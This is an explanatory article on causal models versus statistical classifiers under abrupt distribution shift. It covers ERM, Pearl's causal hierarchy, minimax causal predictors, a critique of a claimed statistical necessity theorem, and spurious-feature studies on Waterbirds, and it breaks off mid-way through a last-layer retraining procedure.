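# Whether statistical classifiers can cope with the abrupt changes that causal models represent

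## Prediction, intervention and the kinds of change in data

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to a case based on the case's features. An email filter, for example, uses the words of a message to label it "spam" or "not spam", and a diagnostic program takes test results and returns a disease. A learning algorithm fits a modern classifier's rules to past cases whose labels people already know. The resulting program captures which features go together with which label, but not what produces the label. This hardly matters while conditions stay the same, but researchers disagree about how useful a classifier is right after an abrupt change, such as when a hospital replaces its equipment or a government changes the law.

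### What training optimises

Fitting requires a measure of error. A loss function ℓ attaches a number to each prediction, for instance 0 if the predicted label is right and 1 if it is wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then picks, from a family of candidate rules f, the rule with the lowest average loss on the n cases in the collection:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

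Here xᵢ stands for the features of case i and yᵢ for its label. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers want to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population from which the cases come. Nobody has data on the whole population, so developers use empirical risk minimisation (ERM) as a practical strategy, in the hope that a rule with low empirical risk also has low risk (*Dive into Deep Learning*, chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*).

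Theory supports the hope, provided that all cases, past and future, come independently from the same probability distribution, a condition abbreviated to "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Given enough such data, several families of algorithms, including neural networks, provably converge on the lowest risk that any rule can achieve. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) counts this condition among the reasons for machine learning's successes, and points out that benchmark builders can guarantee it by how they construct the training and test sets. Outside the benchmark, nobody guarantees it. If the condition fails, the classifier may still perform well, but there is no longer a justification for treating its past error rate as a forecast of its future one.

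### A barometer and a storm

A standard example from the philosophy of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits to Richard Jeffrey, illustrates the difficulty. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and shortly afterwards brings a storm, but the barometer does not affect the weather.

Let D stand for a pressure drop, S for a storm and B for the barometer reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure drops on 30% of days. A storm follows on 80% of days with a drop and 10% of days without one. The barometer reads low on 95% of days with a drop and 5% of days without one. Once we know whether the pressure dropped, the reading adds no information about the storm.

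A forecaster who sees only the barometer wants to know P(S | B low), the probability of a storm given a low reading. The calculation goes through the pressure:

- P(B low) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32
- P(S and B low) = 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2315
- P(S | B low) = 0.2315 / 0.32 ≈ 0.72

The same arithmetic fills in the complete joint distribution of reading and weather, which is everything that a long record of the two could ever reveal:

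| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 0.2315 | 0.0885 | 0.32 |
| Normal reading | 0.0785 | 0.6015 | 0.68 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1 |

A classifier whose only feature is the barometer reading can use one of four rules. "Always forecast a storm" is wrong on 69% of days and "never forecast a storm" on 31%. "Forecast a storm when the reading is low" is wrong on 16.7%, and its reverse on 83.3%. With enough days on record, ERM selects the rule with 16.7% error, which is a good rule for a ship's captain to follow.

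Now suppose that someone tampers with the barometer so that it reads low every day. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to give such acts a mathematics, writes this as do(B low), to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. The pressure still drops on 30% of days, and storms follow drops as they did before:

P(S | do(B low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

After the tampering, a low reading is evidence of the tampering rather than of a pressure drop, so the probability of a storm given a low reading is just the ordinary frequency of storms, 31%. The rule that ERM selected now forecasts a storm every day and is wrong on 69% of days.

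The same arithmetic applies to an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman likely both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines. Her probability of migraine is about 0.65 on days when she happens to eat a banana, but 0.26 if an intervention makes her eat one regardless of what would normally lead her to.

The overall frequency of storms in the table above is 0.31, but nothing in the table identifies that figure as the answer to a question about tampering. Suppose low readings caused storms, with probability 0.72 after a low reading and 0.12 after a normal one, and the barometer read low on 32% of days. The data would match the table to rounding, and tampering to force a low reading would produce storms on 72% of days. If storms caused low readings instead, suitable probabilities would also reproduce the table,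 but tampering would leave storms at 31%. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues make the same observation about storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and observations of the two quantities cannot distinguish these explanations without further assumptions.

Recording the pressure as well rules out some incorrect causal models, but not all of them. A chain in which the barometer reading causes the pressure and the pressure causes the storm still fits the frequencies of all three variables exactly. Only prior knowledge of what barometers are rules it out.

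### Mechanisms and causal models

The calculation that produced 0.31 relied on a causal model. Such a model has two parts. One is a graph whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, here from D to B and from D to S, with no loops. The other is a mechanism for each variable, meaning the process that produces it from its direct causes. The barometer model has three mechanisms, and their product is the joint distribution:

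P(D, B, S) = P(D) × P(B | D) × P(S | D)

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes each mechanism as an equation that computes a variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. These equations have a direction, from causes to effect. The equation "symptom = β × disease + other factors" can be solved algebraically for the disease, but reading the result as a mechanism would wrongly imply that symptoms cause diseases.

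An intervention do(X = x) deletes the mechanism for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves all the other mechanisms alone. On the graph, it cuts every arrow that points into X. If the model leaves out no common causes of its variables, the new distribution follows from the truncated factorisation formula:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables other than X

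The symbol paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes ("parents") of variable i. The formula applies to combinations of values in which X equals x; all others have probability zero. For the barometer, it removes the factor P(B | D) and leaves P(D) × P(S | D). Summing this over days with and without a pressure drop gives 0.31 again. A milder intervention replaces a variable's mechanism without fixing its value, as when a barometer begins to stick. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call this a soft intervention.

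All of this assumes that replacing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In their example, the joint distribution of altitude and temperature at weather stations may differ considerably between Austria and Switzerland, because the two countries have different proportions of high and low ground. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it, but the distribution of altitude at a given temperature may differ. From this they derive the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms while the rest stay the same. The barometer example fits this hypothesis, since tampering replaces only one of the three factors in the causal product above. If the record is instead split into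 P(B) × P(S | B), both factors change. For low readings, P(B) rises from 0.32 to 1 and P(S | B) falls from 0.72 to 0.31. The principle is an assumption about the world that is plausible for physics but less obviously safe where people respond to each other.

The pressure drop in the example is a confounder, a common cause of a feature and the label. Confounders often go unrecorded. Here the pressure drop explains the entire association between the reading and the storm, but in other cases a confounder may only inflate or mask a real influence. A setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital, a country or a year, is usually called an environment. An association is a spurious correlation if it helps prediction in the training data but weakens or reverses in another environment.

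Features differ in how they relate to the label. A causal feature influences the label, as pressure influences storms. An anti-causal feature is one that the label influences, such as a barometer reading when the task is to infer a drop in pressure. When the task is to forecast storms, the reading is neither, because only a confounder, pressure, links it to storms. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) treats a mixture of all three kinds of feature as normal in real problems.

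The distinction between causal and anti-causal prediction goes back to Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, who regard the anti-causal direction as ubiquitous in machine learning. In their handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that recognises the digit predicts the cause from its effect. A character in the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) maintains instead that most supervised problems, including image classification, are causal. The causal structure depends largely on what the label records. A label that an annotator wrote down after looking at a picture is an effect of the picture, whereas a biopsy result and an X-ray of the same patient are both effects of the tumour.

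### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers mostly classify changes in data by their statistical form. They write X for the features and Y for the label, and ask which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) has changed between training and use. They call any such change distribution shift, and describe data from the changed distribution as "out-of-distribution".

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features, P(X), changes while the label's dependence on them, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The assumption that P(Y | X) stays the same is natural if the features cause the label. Even when it holds, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues warn that a rule fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the training cases were plentiful,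 and new cases may lie elsewhere.

Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs while the distribution of features given each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose that 90% of people with flu have a fever and 5% of people without it do. In summer, when 1% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 15% chance of having it. In a winter outbreak, when 10% have flu, the chance is 67%, although the fever rates have not changed. A classifier that learned its probabilities in summer will miss many cases in the winter outbreak. In principle, it is easy to correct the classifier by keeping P(X | Y), substituting the new frequency of flu, and recomputing P(Y | X) with Bayes' rule.

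Concept shift means that P(Y | X) itself changes. The same fizzy drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another, so a program that learned to name drinks in the first region will mislabel them in the second. *Dive into Deep Learning* considers this kind of shift much harder to correct in a principled way. In an extreme case, such as a task that switches overnight from separating cats and dogs to separating white and black animals, it recommends collecting new labels and starting again.

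The three kinds overlap. In the flu example, the label shift also moved P(Y | X) from 15% to 67%. Some authors therefore use narrower definitions. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) reserve "concept shift" for cases where P(X) stays constant. They add a category for cases where P(X | Y) changes but label frequencies stay stable, as when a new scanner makes the same disease look different. They also report that in healthcare several components usually change together.

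A more serious limitation is that these categories describe how the data change without identifying the cause. Tampering with the barometer is a concept shift for a classifier that relies on its reading, since P(S | B low) falls from 0.72 to 0.31, even though nothing about storms has changed. The same tampering is no shift for a classifier that uses the pressure itself. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that performs well in one hospital and badly in another. The distributions of the inputs differ, so the investigators apply the usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The proper remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

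Any method for coping with a change in the data must assume something about that change. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which every animal now called a cat becomes a dog and vice versa, while the pictures stay the same. No method could distinguish this from no change at all using only unlabelled pictures.

### What counts as an abrupt change

Shifts also differ in speed. Researchers who study data streams, where cases arrive one after another, describe an abrupt change as a step in time. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) formalises this as data that follow one distribution, P_A, until a moment t₀ and another, P_B, from then on. This definition does not specify what changed in the process that generates the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) defines an abrupt change causally, as an instantaneous change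 in the underlying causal model. In this sense, a discontinuity, or structural break, is the sudden replacement of one or more mechanisms. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives equipment failure and the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumers as typical examples.

Slower changes can be gradual or incremental. In gradual drift, the old and new models coexist for a time, and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. In incremental drift, the parameters of a single model change slowly. If a weather service replaces its barometers with a faulty make one station at a time, its pooled records will show gradual drift. A slow leak in one instrument produces incremental drift, while overnight tampering produces an abrupt change.

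The difference matters because slow drift leaves developers time to adapt, often by continuing to train the existing network on recent cases. After a sudden break, even a program that updates constantly relies partly on outdated data for a while. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* derives the lag for an estimator that discounts old observations exponentially. If the discount is 1% per observation, half of the estimator's weight still rests on the old distribution some 69 observations after the break. Those observations must be labelled, and in medicine or lending the labels may take months or years to arrive.

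Sudden and slow changes are less distinct than the formulas suggest. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) objects that the usual definitions tacitly assume a stable period before and after each change. Without such periods, a series of small abrupt changes looks the same as one long drift. Whether a change counts as abrupt therefore depends on how fast it happens relative to how often new labelled cases arrive.

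A jump in a function's value is different from a change in the function itself. Suppose the barometer model used pressure in hectopascals, and the probability of a storm rose from 0.1 to 0.8 as pressure fell by a few units around some critical level. The curve would be smooth but steep, and the mechanism would be unchanged. A classifier that has seen enough days on either side of the steep stretch can learn it like any other part of the curve. The kind of discontinuity that matters here replaces the curve, so that the same pressure now goes with a different probability of a storm, and no number of observations from before the break can show the new curve.

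The causal school holds that a classifier relying on spurious features will fail once mechanisms change, and that only a causal model can give the probabilities that hold afterwards. Pearl supplied the school's mathematics, and *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a recent and uncompromising statement of its position. Defenders of deep learning reply that networks trained only to predict still acquire causally useful features. The two camps disagree about how much ordinary training data, particularly data from many environments, can reveal about mechanisms. A more empirical group holds that using every predictive feature, causal or not, gives the best results in practice. It disagrees with the causal school about how often the changes that classifiers encounter are severe enough to turn a helpful correlation into a harmful one.

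## The case that associations cannot settle what happens after a change

Members of the causal school accept that machine learning estimates P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the features, very well. Their main argument is that neither this probability nor even the complete joint distribution determines what will happen once a mechanism changes. If they are right, a larger network or a longer record does not help, because the joint distribution lacks the necessary information.

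### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what one observation implies about another. For example, a shop can use its sales records to estimate the probability that a customer who buys toothpaste also buys floss, written P(y | x).

The second level is intervention, P(y | do(x)), which covers questions such as "What happens if we double the price?" A shop's records may include days when the price was twice as high, but it was high for some reason, perhaps a shortage, and customers may respond differently if the shop simply decides to double it. This difference can reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which patients who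 take a drug survive 43 percentage points more often than patients who do not. Yet if a health official ordered everybody to take the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors are skilled at choosing the patients who benefit. A classifier that uses the prescription to predict survival would work well until the order and badly afterwards.

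The third level consists of counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a particular case whose outcome we already know. Even a randomised trial, which measures the second level directly, may not answer them. Suppose that half of the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups of a trial, and the rest die. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without the drug in the second.

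If we can use a model to answer questions at one level, we can also use it to answer questions at lower levels, but not necessarily at higher ones. The second level matters most for a classifier whose data may change, because replacing a mechanism is an intervention.

Pearl places all of deep learning on the first level, next to textbook curve fitting. Researchers often object that curve fitting maximises fit, while deep learning tries hard to avoid overfitting. Pearl replies that a system remains on the first level, whatever its objective, as long as it optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside them. He argues that robustness to changing conditions "requires a causal model of the environment", because associations do not identify which mechanisms a change has affected. He makes an exception for changes that are "localized and identified".

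In later work he keeps this diagnosis but specifies more clearly what machine learning can and cannot do. A follow-up article, Pearl (2018), lists seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of associational learning. In an interview, Pearl (2022) separates identification from estimation. Identification means using causal assumptions to derive a formula that expresses the answer in terms of the available data. Estimation is then computing that formula from a finite sample. He says machine learning excels at estimation but is "almost helpless" at identification.

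### Two causal models with the same joint distribution

A small example can prove the central point. Let X be a feature and Y a label. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree in 90% of cases. Both are therefore 1 in 45% of cases and both 0 in 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%.

At least two causal models produce these figures:

- Model A: a coin toss sets X. Y then copies X, with a 10% chance of error.
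- Model B: a coin toss sets Y. X then copies Y, with a 10% chance of error.

Now suppose an outside intervention sets X to 1. In model A, Y still copies X, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. In model B, the intervention removes the mechanism that made X follow Y, and a coin toss still determines Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5.

A learning algorithm computes its answer from data and perhaps some random numbers. Since both models generate every possible data set with the same probability, the algorithm must give the same answers, with the same frequencies, in both. An answer of 0.9 is off by 0.4 in model B, and an answer of 0.7 is off by 0.2 in each model. More data cannot help, because the two distributions are identical.

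ERM selects the rule "predict that Y equals X", which has a 10% error rate in both models, and no test on held-out data would reveal a difference between them. Suppose that an independent coin toss then determines X. The rule's error rate stays at 10% in model A but rises to 50% in model B. If instead the mechanism for X in model B reverses, so that X is usually the opposite of Y, the error rate rises to 90%.

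Knowing that X comes before Y would rule out model B, but not a model C in which an unrecorded coin toss sets X exactly and Y with a 10% chance of error. The barometer and the storm have this structure. Model C again has the same joint distribution, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is again 0.5.

A feature with no correlation to the label can also matter after a change. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of patients take a drug, and the recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who don't. These figures could arise because the drug is useless, or because a quarter of all patients need the drug to recover and none of them take it. In the second case, giving the drug to everyone raises recovery from 50% to 75%. A classifier trained on the original records would have had no reason to use the drug as a feature.

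The data do narrow the possibilities. In the example with X and Y, 45% of cases already have X = 1 and Y = 1, and 5% have X = 1 and Y = 0. Setting X to 1 should not change Y in these cases. Y is uncertain only in the other half, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must lie between 0.45 and 0.95. That range is too wide to show whether the classifier's rule is worth keeping.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that such pairs of models are typical. It concerns fully specified causal models, which include every mechanism and the probabilities of all background factors. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that agrees with it on the lower level also agrees on the higher. If the second level collapsed to the first, correlations would be enough to determine the effects of all interventions, but the theorem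 shows that the levels almost never collapse.

"Almost never" has a technical meaning here. If all models that give the same answers on all three levels count as a single point, these points fill a region of a finite-dimensional space. The points at which any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero, so the probability of drawing a model with a collapse from any smooth distribution over the region is zero. Collapse can still occur. For example, if a coin toss sets X and Y copies X without error, experiments determine all the counterfactuals as well.

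Special cases such as exact copying may well be more common in nature than their volume in a space of models suggests. This caveat hardly matters for classifiers, because the word "almost" is needed only for the step from the second level to the third. The second level never collapses to the first, since for every causal model there is another with the same joint distribution but different effects of interventions. If the variables depend on each other, the other model can have a single hidden cause set all of them, as in model C. If they are independent, it can add an influence that other factors mask, as in the drug example.

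The theorem, however, rules out only a general method for inferring the effects of interventions from the joint distribution alone. It does not show that every question about an intervention is unanswerable, and Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. A learner can overcome this limit by using additional assumptions or additional kinds of data.

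Assumptions are the normal route. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, even define the field partly by its need for assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. Suppose a variable Z influences both X and Y, and nothing else does. Then:

P(Y | do(X)) = the sum over z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

For the barometer, with pressure as Z, this is the sum that gave 0.31. All the numbers on the right-hand side come from passive observation, and the causal graph only justifies combining them this way. Pearl points out that if X may also influence Y, data on the three variables cannot contradict this graph. The answer then depends on the assumption that the graph is correct.

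The other route is to collect data from more than one joint distribution. Randomised trials are the clearest case, but Schölkopf and colleagues also describe an intermediate kind, which researchers collect passively while unknown interventions change the distribution. Records from many hospitals over many years are an example. Suppose we know that X's mechanism differs between two hospitals and that Y's does not. If model A is correct, the frequency of Y will usually differ between the hospitals while P(Y | X) stays the same. If model B is correct, the frequency of Y stays the same and P(Y | X) differs. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method, tries to use such comparisons.

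The theorem therefore does not show that a particular trained system has no access to the second level. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, by the statistician Ernest Fokoué, concludes from it that virtually all current language models are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". But these models train on text that includes reports of randomised trials and explanations of how things work, which state second-level facts in words. Their architecture and training method also act as assumptions, and the theorem does not establish how good those assumptions are.

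### What independent mechanisms add

The results so far show that a classifier may lack the information it needs. They do not explain why a causal model should be more durable, since a change might in principle alter all of its mechanisms at once. The principle of independent causal mechanisms is meant to fill this gap. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a change to one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one mechanism provides no information about the others. They make the second assumption precise using data compression. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their descriptions together saves no space over compressing them separately.

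The second assumption has a testable consequence. If X causes Y, the distribution of X should contain no information about P(Y | X), so additional unlabelled cases should not improve a classifier, though they might if Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues report that experiments have corroborated this pattern, which gives the principle some support independent of intuitions about physics.

The practical benefit comes from their hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. Someone with the causal model can then keep most of it and re-estimate the rest from a few new cases. In the flu example, the winter outbreak changes only one number in the causal model, the frequency of flu. With 20 binary symptoms instead of just fever, P(Y | X) has about a million entries, any of which may change, but that frequency is still the only number to re-estimate in the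 causal model.

The hypothesis applies only to "small distribution changes" and is qualified by the word "usually". Some abrupt changes, such as the tampering with the barometer, fit it well. But a pandemic may change who falls ill, who goes to hospital and how doctors test them, all within a few weeks. The hypothesis also assumes that we know which variables the mechanisms belong to. A program that classifies photographs receives pixels, and Schölkopf and colleagues list recovering causal variables from such low-level data among the serious unsolved problems.

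### Why direct causes minimise the worst case

Suppose that developers cannot foresee which change will occur. One cautious policy is to choose the predictor whose largest error, across all the environments that might arise, is as small as possible. Statisticians call this the minimax predictor. With squared error as the loss, it is the function f that minimises

the maximum over all environments e in F of E_e[(Y − f(X))²]

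where F is the set of possible environments and E_e is the average in environment e. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the central result for linear models. If F contains every environment that neither acts directly on Y nor alters the mechanism that produces Y from its causes, the minimax predictor is the causal one. It uses only the direct causes of Y and weights them as Y's own mechanism does. Part of the idea is old: the economist Trygve Haavelmo recognised in 1943 that the relationship between a variable and its causes remains the same under such changes.

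An example shows why the result holds. Let C be a cause of Y and S a symptom of it, with

Y = C + N and S = Y + M

where C, N and M are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor from C alone is C itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The best predictor from both features is the average of C and S, with an error of only 0.5. ERM will therefore use both. The table gives the errors of these two predictors after various changes to the mechanism of S.

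| Mechanism of S after the change | Error using C and S | Error using C alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: S = Y + M | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weaker: S = 0.5Y + M | 0.875 | 1 |
| No link to Y: S = M | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reversed: S = −Y + M | 3.5 | 1 |
| Stuck: S = 10 | 26.25 | 1 |

When S has no link to Y, no predictor can achieve an error below 1, so every predictor has a worst-case error of at least 1. The error of the predictor that uses C alone never exceeds 1 in any of these environments, so no predictor has a lower worst-case error. Similar reasoning applies to a classifier's error rate. For any environment, one can imagine another in which the causes have the same distribution and all the other features are noise.

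*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* proves a more general version, for any set of features whose relationship to Y is the same in all the training environments and in the new one. Developers can use their training data to check whether the relationship is the same across the training environments, but not whether it stays the same in the new one, which they have not seen.

The same paper compares average errors in a setting much like the one in the table. If the coefficient that links S to Y varies randomly around zero from one environment to the next, the causal predictor is at least as good on average as one that pools the training data and uses every feature. If the coefficient varies around some other value, this is certain only if the variation is large enough.

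Which predictor has the lower worst-case error also depends on how large the changes can be. In the table, the predictor that uses both features still does better when the coefficient linking Y and S has halved. It does worse only when the coefficient drops below about 0.38 or rises above about 2.62. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) note in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that for linear models and interventions of limited strength, other predictors can have a lower worst-case error than the causal one. Tests with tabular data provide some evidence of how strong the shifts are in practice.

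Some features are worth using even though they are not causes. Suppose there is a second symptom, T = Y + noise of variance 1, whose mechanism never changes. A predictor that averages C and T has an error of 0.5 in every row of the table. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that uses such stable features and tests it on predicting the severity of Alzheimer's disease across groups of patients. The paper also reports that using all the stable information is not always best. In its counterexample, Y influences a feature whose mechanism can change, and Y and that feature both influence a stable feature. Adding the stable feature then increases the worst-case error. The method requires every mechanism that may change after training to have already differed between at least two training environments.

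Restricting a predictor to causal features does not protect it against hidden confounders, so a further condition is that the data include every direct cause of Y, or at least those that also influence the features. Suppose that H is a hidden cause, X = H + E and Y = X + H, where H and E are independent with variance 1. X is a cause of Y with a true coefficient of 1, but because X is correlated with H, ERM gives it a coefficient of 1.5. This reduces the training error from 1 to 0.5. If an intervention then sets X independently of H, with the same variance as before, the ERM rule's error rises to 1.5, while a rule with the true coefficient still has an error of 1.

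*Causality and Generalizability* (2021) proves that the true causal function still has the lowest worst-case error in such a setting if at least one of the possible interventions removes the confounding. Finding that function is difficult. Christiansen and colleagues use additional variables that affect Y only through X, a standard technique in economics. They also show that if interventions can push the features beyond the range of the training data, one needs strong assumptions about the function's shape.

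Finally, the mechanism of Y must stay the same. This condition excludes some of the most important abrupt changes, such as a new strain of a virus that affects different people. Suppose that in the first example the mechanism of Y changes to Y = −C + N, while S still equals Y + M. The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 5. The predictor that uses both features has an error of only 1.5, because the symptom still depends on the disease in the same way. Direct causes can therefore be the most dangerous features to rely on when Y's own mechanism changes, even though they are the safest when only other mechanisms change.

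### A claim of statistical necessity

Fokoué presents what he calls a Statistical Necessity Theorem, which has three parts. The first is that any predictor that uses spurious features will have an error above R*, the lowest error that the causal mechanism allows, in at least one environment. The second is that a predictor built on "causally invariant" features achieves R* in every environment. The third is that ERM in a single environment will use spurious features if they are available there, and will therefore fail in other environments.

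The second part is close to the minimax result and needs the same conditions. Its proof assumes that the equation for Y never changes. It also equates the observed probability of Y given the causal features with the probability under intervention, which is wrong if there are hidden confounders. The phrase "however the environments vary" is therefore too strong, and so is the paper's conclusion that causal features are optimal in every environment. In the first row of the table, for example, the causal predictor has twice the error of its competitor.

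The proof of the first part has two gaps. It assumes that a feature whose relationship to Y never changes must be causal, but the stable symptom T is a counterexample. It also concludes that the error must exceed R* whenever a relationship has changed, but in the table's row with the weaker link, the relationship between S and Y has changed and the error is still below 1. The claim becomes defensible if the environments include sufficiently strong changes to every non-causal feature, but the theorem does not state that condition.

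The paper's abstract makes an even stronger claim, that any algorithm with guarantees outside its training distribution must implicitly encode causal structure. The theorem compares predictors that use different features and is not about what a successful learner must contain. Richens and Everitt prove a result about what such a learner must contain, but from different premises.

In one of Fokoué's simulations, the shape of an object determines its label, and its colour agrees with the label in a proportion p of the training cases but only 1 − p of the test cases. At p = 0.98, ERM's accuracy on the test cases falls to 14%, while a predictor that uses only shape stays near 85%. This fairly illustrates how badly ERM can fail when a correlation reverses completely.

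Another simulation is less convincing. A hidden variable Z influences the label and a spurious feature, and the link between Z and that feature changes sign after training. ERM's error grows about 18-fold, while the "causally adjusted" predictor's error grows by only 6%. But the adjusted predictor receives Z, which is a direct cause of the label, and ERM does not. The feature that the paper calls causal is, according to its own equations, only a noisy measurement of another cause. If ERM had also received Z, it would have given the spurious feature almost no weight with enough data, because that feature adds no information about the label once Z is known.

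## The case that networks trained to predict learn causally useful features

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what anyone can infer from a joint distribution, but it does not determine which features a particular trained network contains. Defenders of deep learning build their case on this. Their case combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a network represents the useful feature, meaning that someone could recover it from the numbers the network computes; that the network relies on this feature by default; and that developers can make it do so with little extra work. Experiments on image classifiers mostly support the claim about representation and contradict the claim about default reliance. Developers can often correct the network with little extra work, but they usually need data in which the misleading correlation is weaker.

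### What a network represents and what it uses

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds cut from some photographs onto backgrounds from others, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, but in the test images only half do.

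The species determines the bird's appearance and, through the makers' pasting rule, the background, so both features are effects of the label. The bird's appearance, which researchers call the core feature, is like the stable symptom T in the earlier example. The background, which they call the spurious feature, is like S, whose mechanism changes. In this debate, a "causally useful" feature is usually a core feature, whether or not it causes the label.

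Shortcut learning is reliance on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalizes this as a case where, during training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information when the classifier is used.

Average accuracy can hide shortcut learning. Of the 4,795 training images in the Waterbirds dataset, only 240 show a waterbird on a land background or a landbird on a water background. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on all 240 of these. Researchers therefore split the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the lowest accuracy in any group. This worst-group accuracy is zero for the background-only classifier.

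Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this measure to distinguish the features a network represents from those it uses. They started with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection. They then trained it by ERM on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, and tested each resulting network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey.

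| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

As the correlation between bird and background in the training data becomes stronger, the networks make more mistakes on birds with the wrong background. Yet with the background removed, they recognise the birds almost equally well, whatever the strength of that correlation. Even the network trained without any mismatched images can tell the birds apart, but its predictions largely follow the background when there is one.

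The earlier training on ImageNet might explain this, since the network had learned to recognise many objects before it saw Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without such training, using artificial images called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to classify. The bottom half is harder to classify and shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determines the label, while the digit on top matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

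The researchers tested whether the trained network still represented the bottom half by fitting a linear classifier to its final features, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. At 95% and 99% agreement, this classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100% agreement, the original network's worst-group accuracy was zero, but the linear classifier could still identify the digits and the clothes. It had trouble only with cars and trucks, the pair that is hardest to tell apart relative to the digit on top. A perfect correlation can therefore prevent a network from representing a complex core feature, but a strong but imperfect one usually does not.

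### Retraining the last layer

If a network already represents the core feature, it may be enough to change how much weight the feature gets. In most classifiers, all layers but the last turn the input into a list of numbers, the features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only this layer, in four steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on all the training data.
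2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Assemble a small data set in which all groups are equally large. To do this, keep every held-out case from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Compute the frozen features for these cases and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

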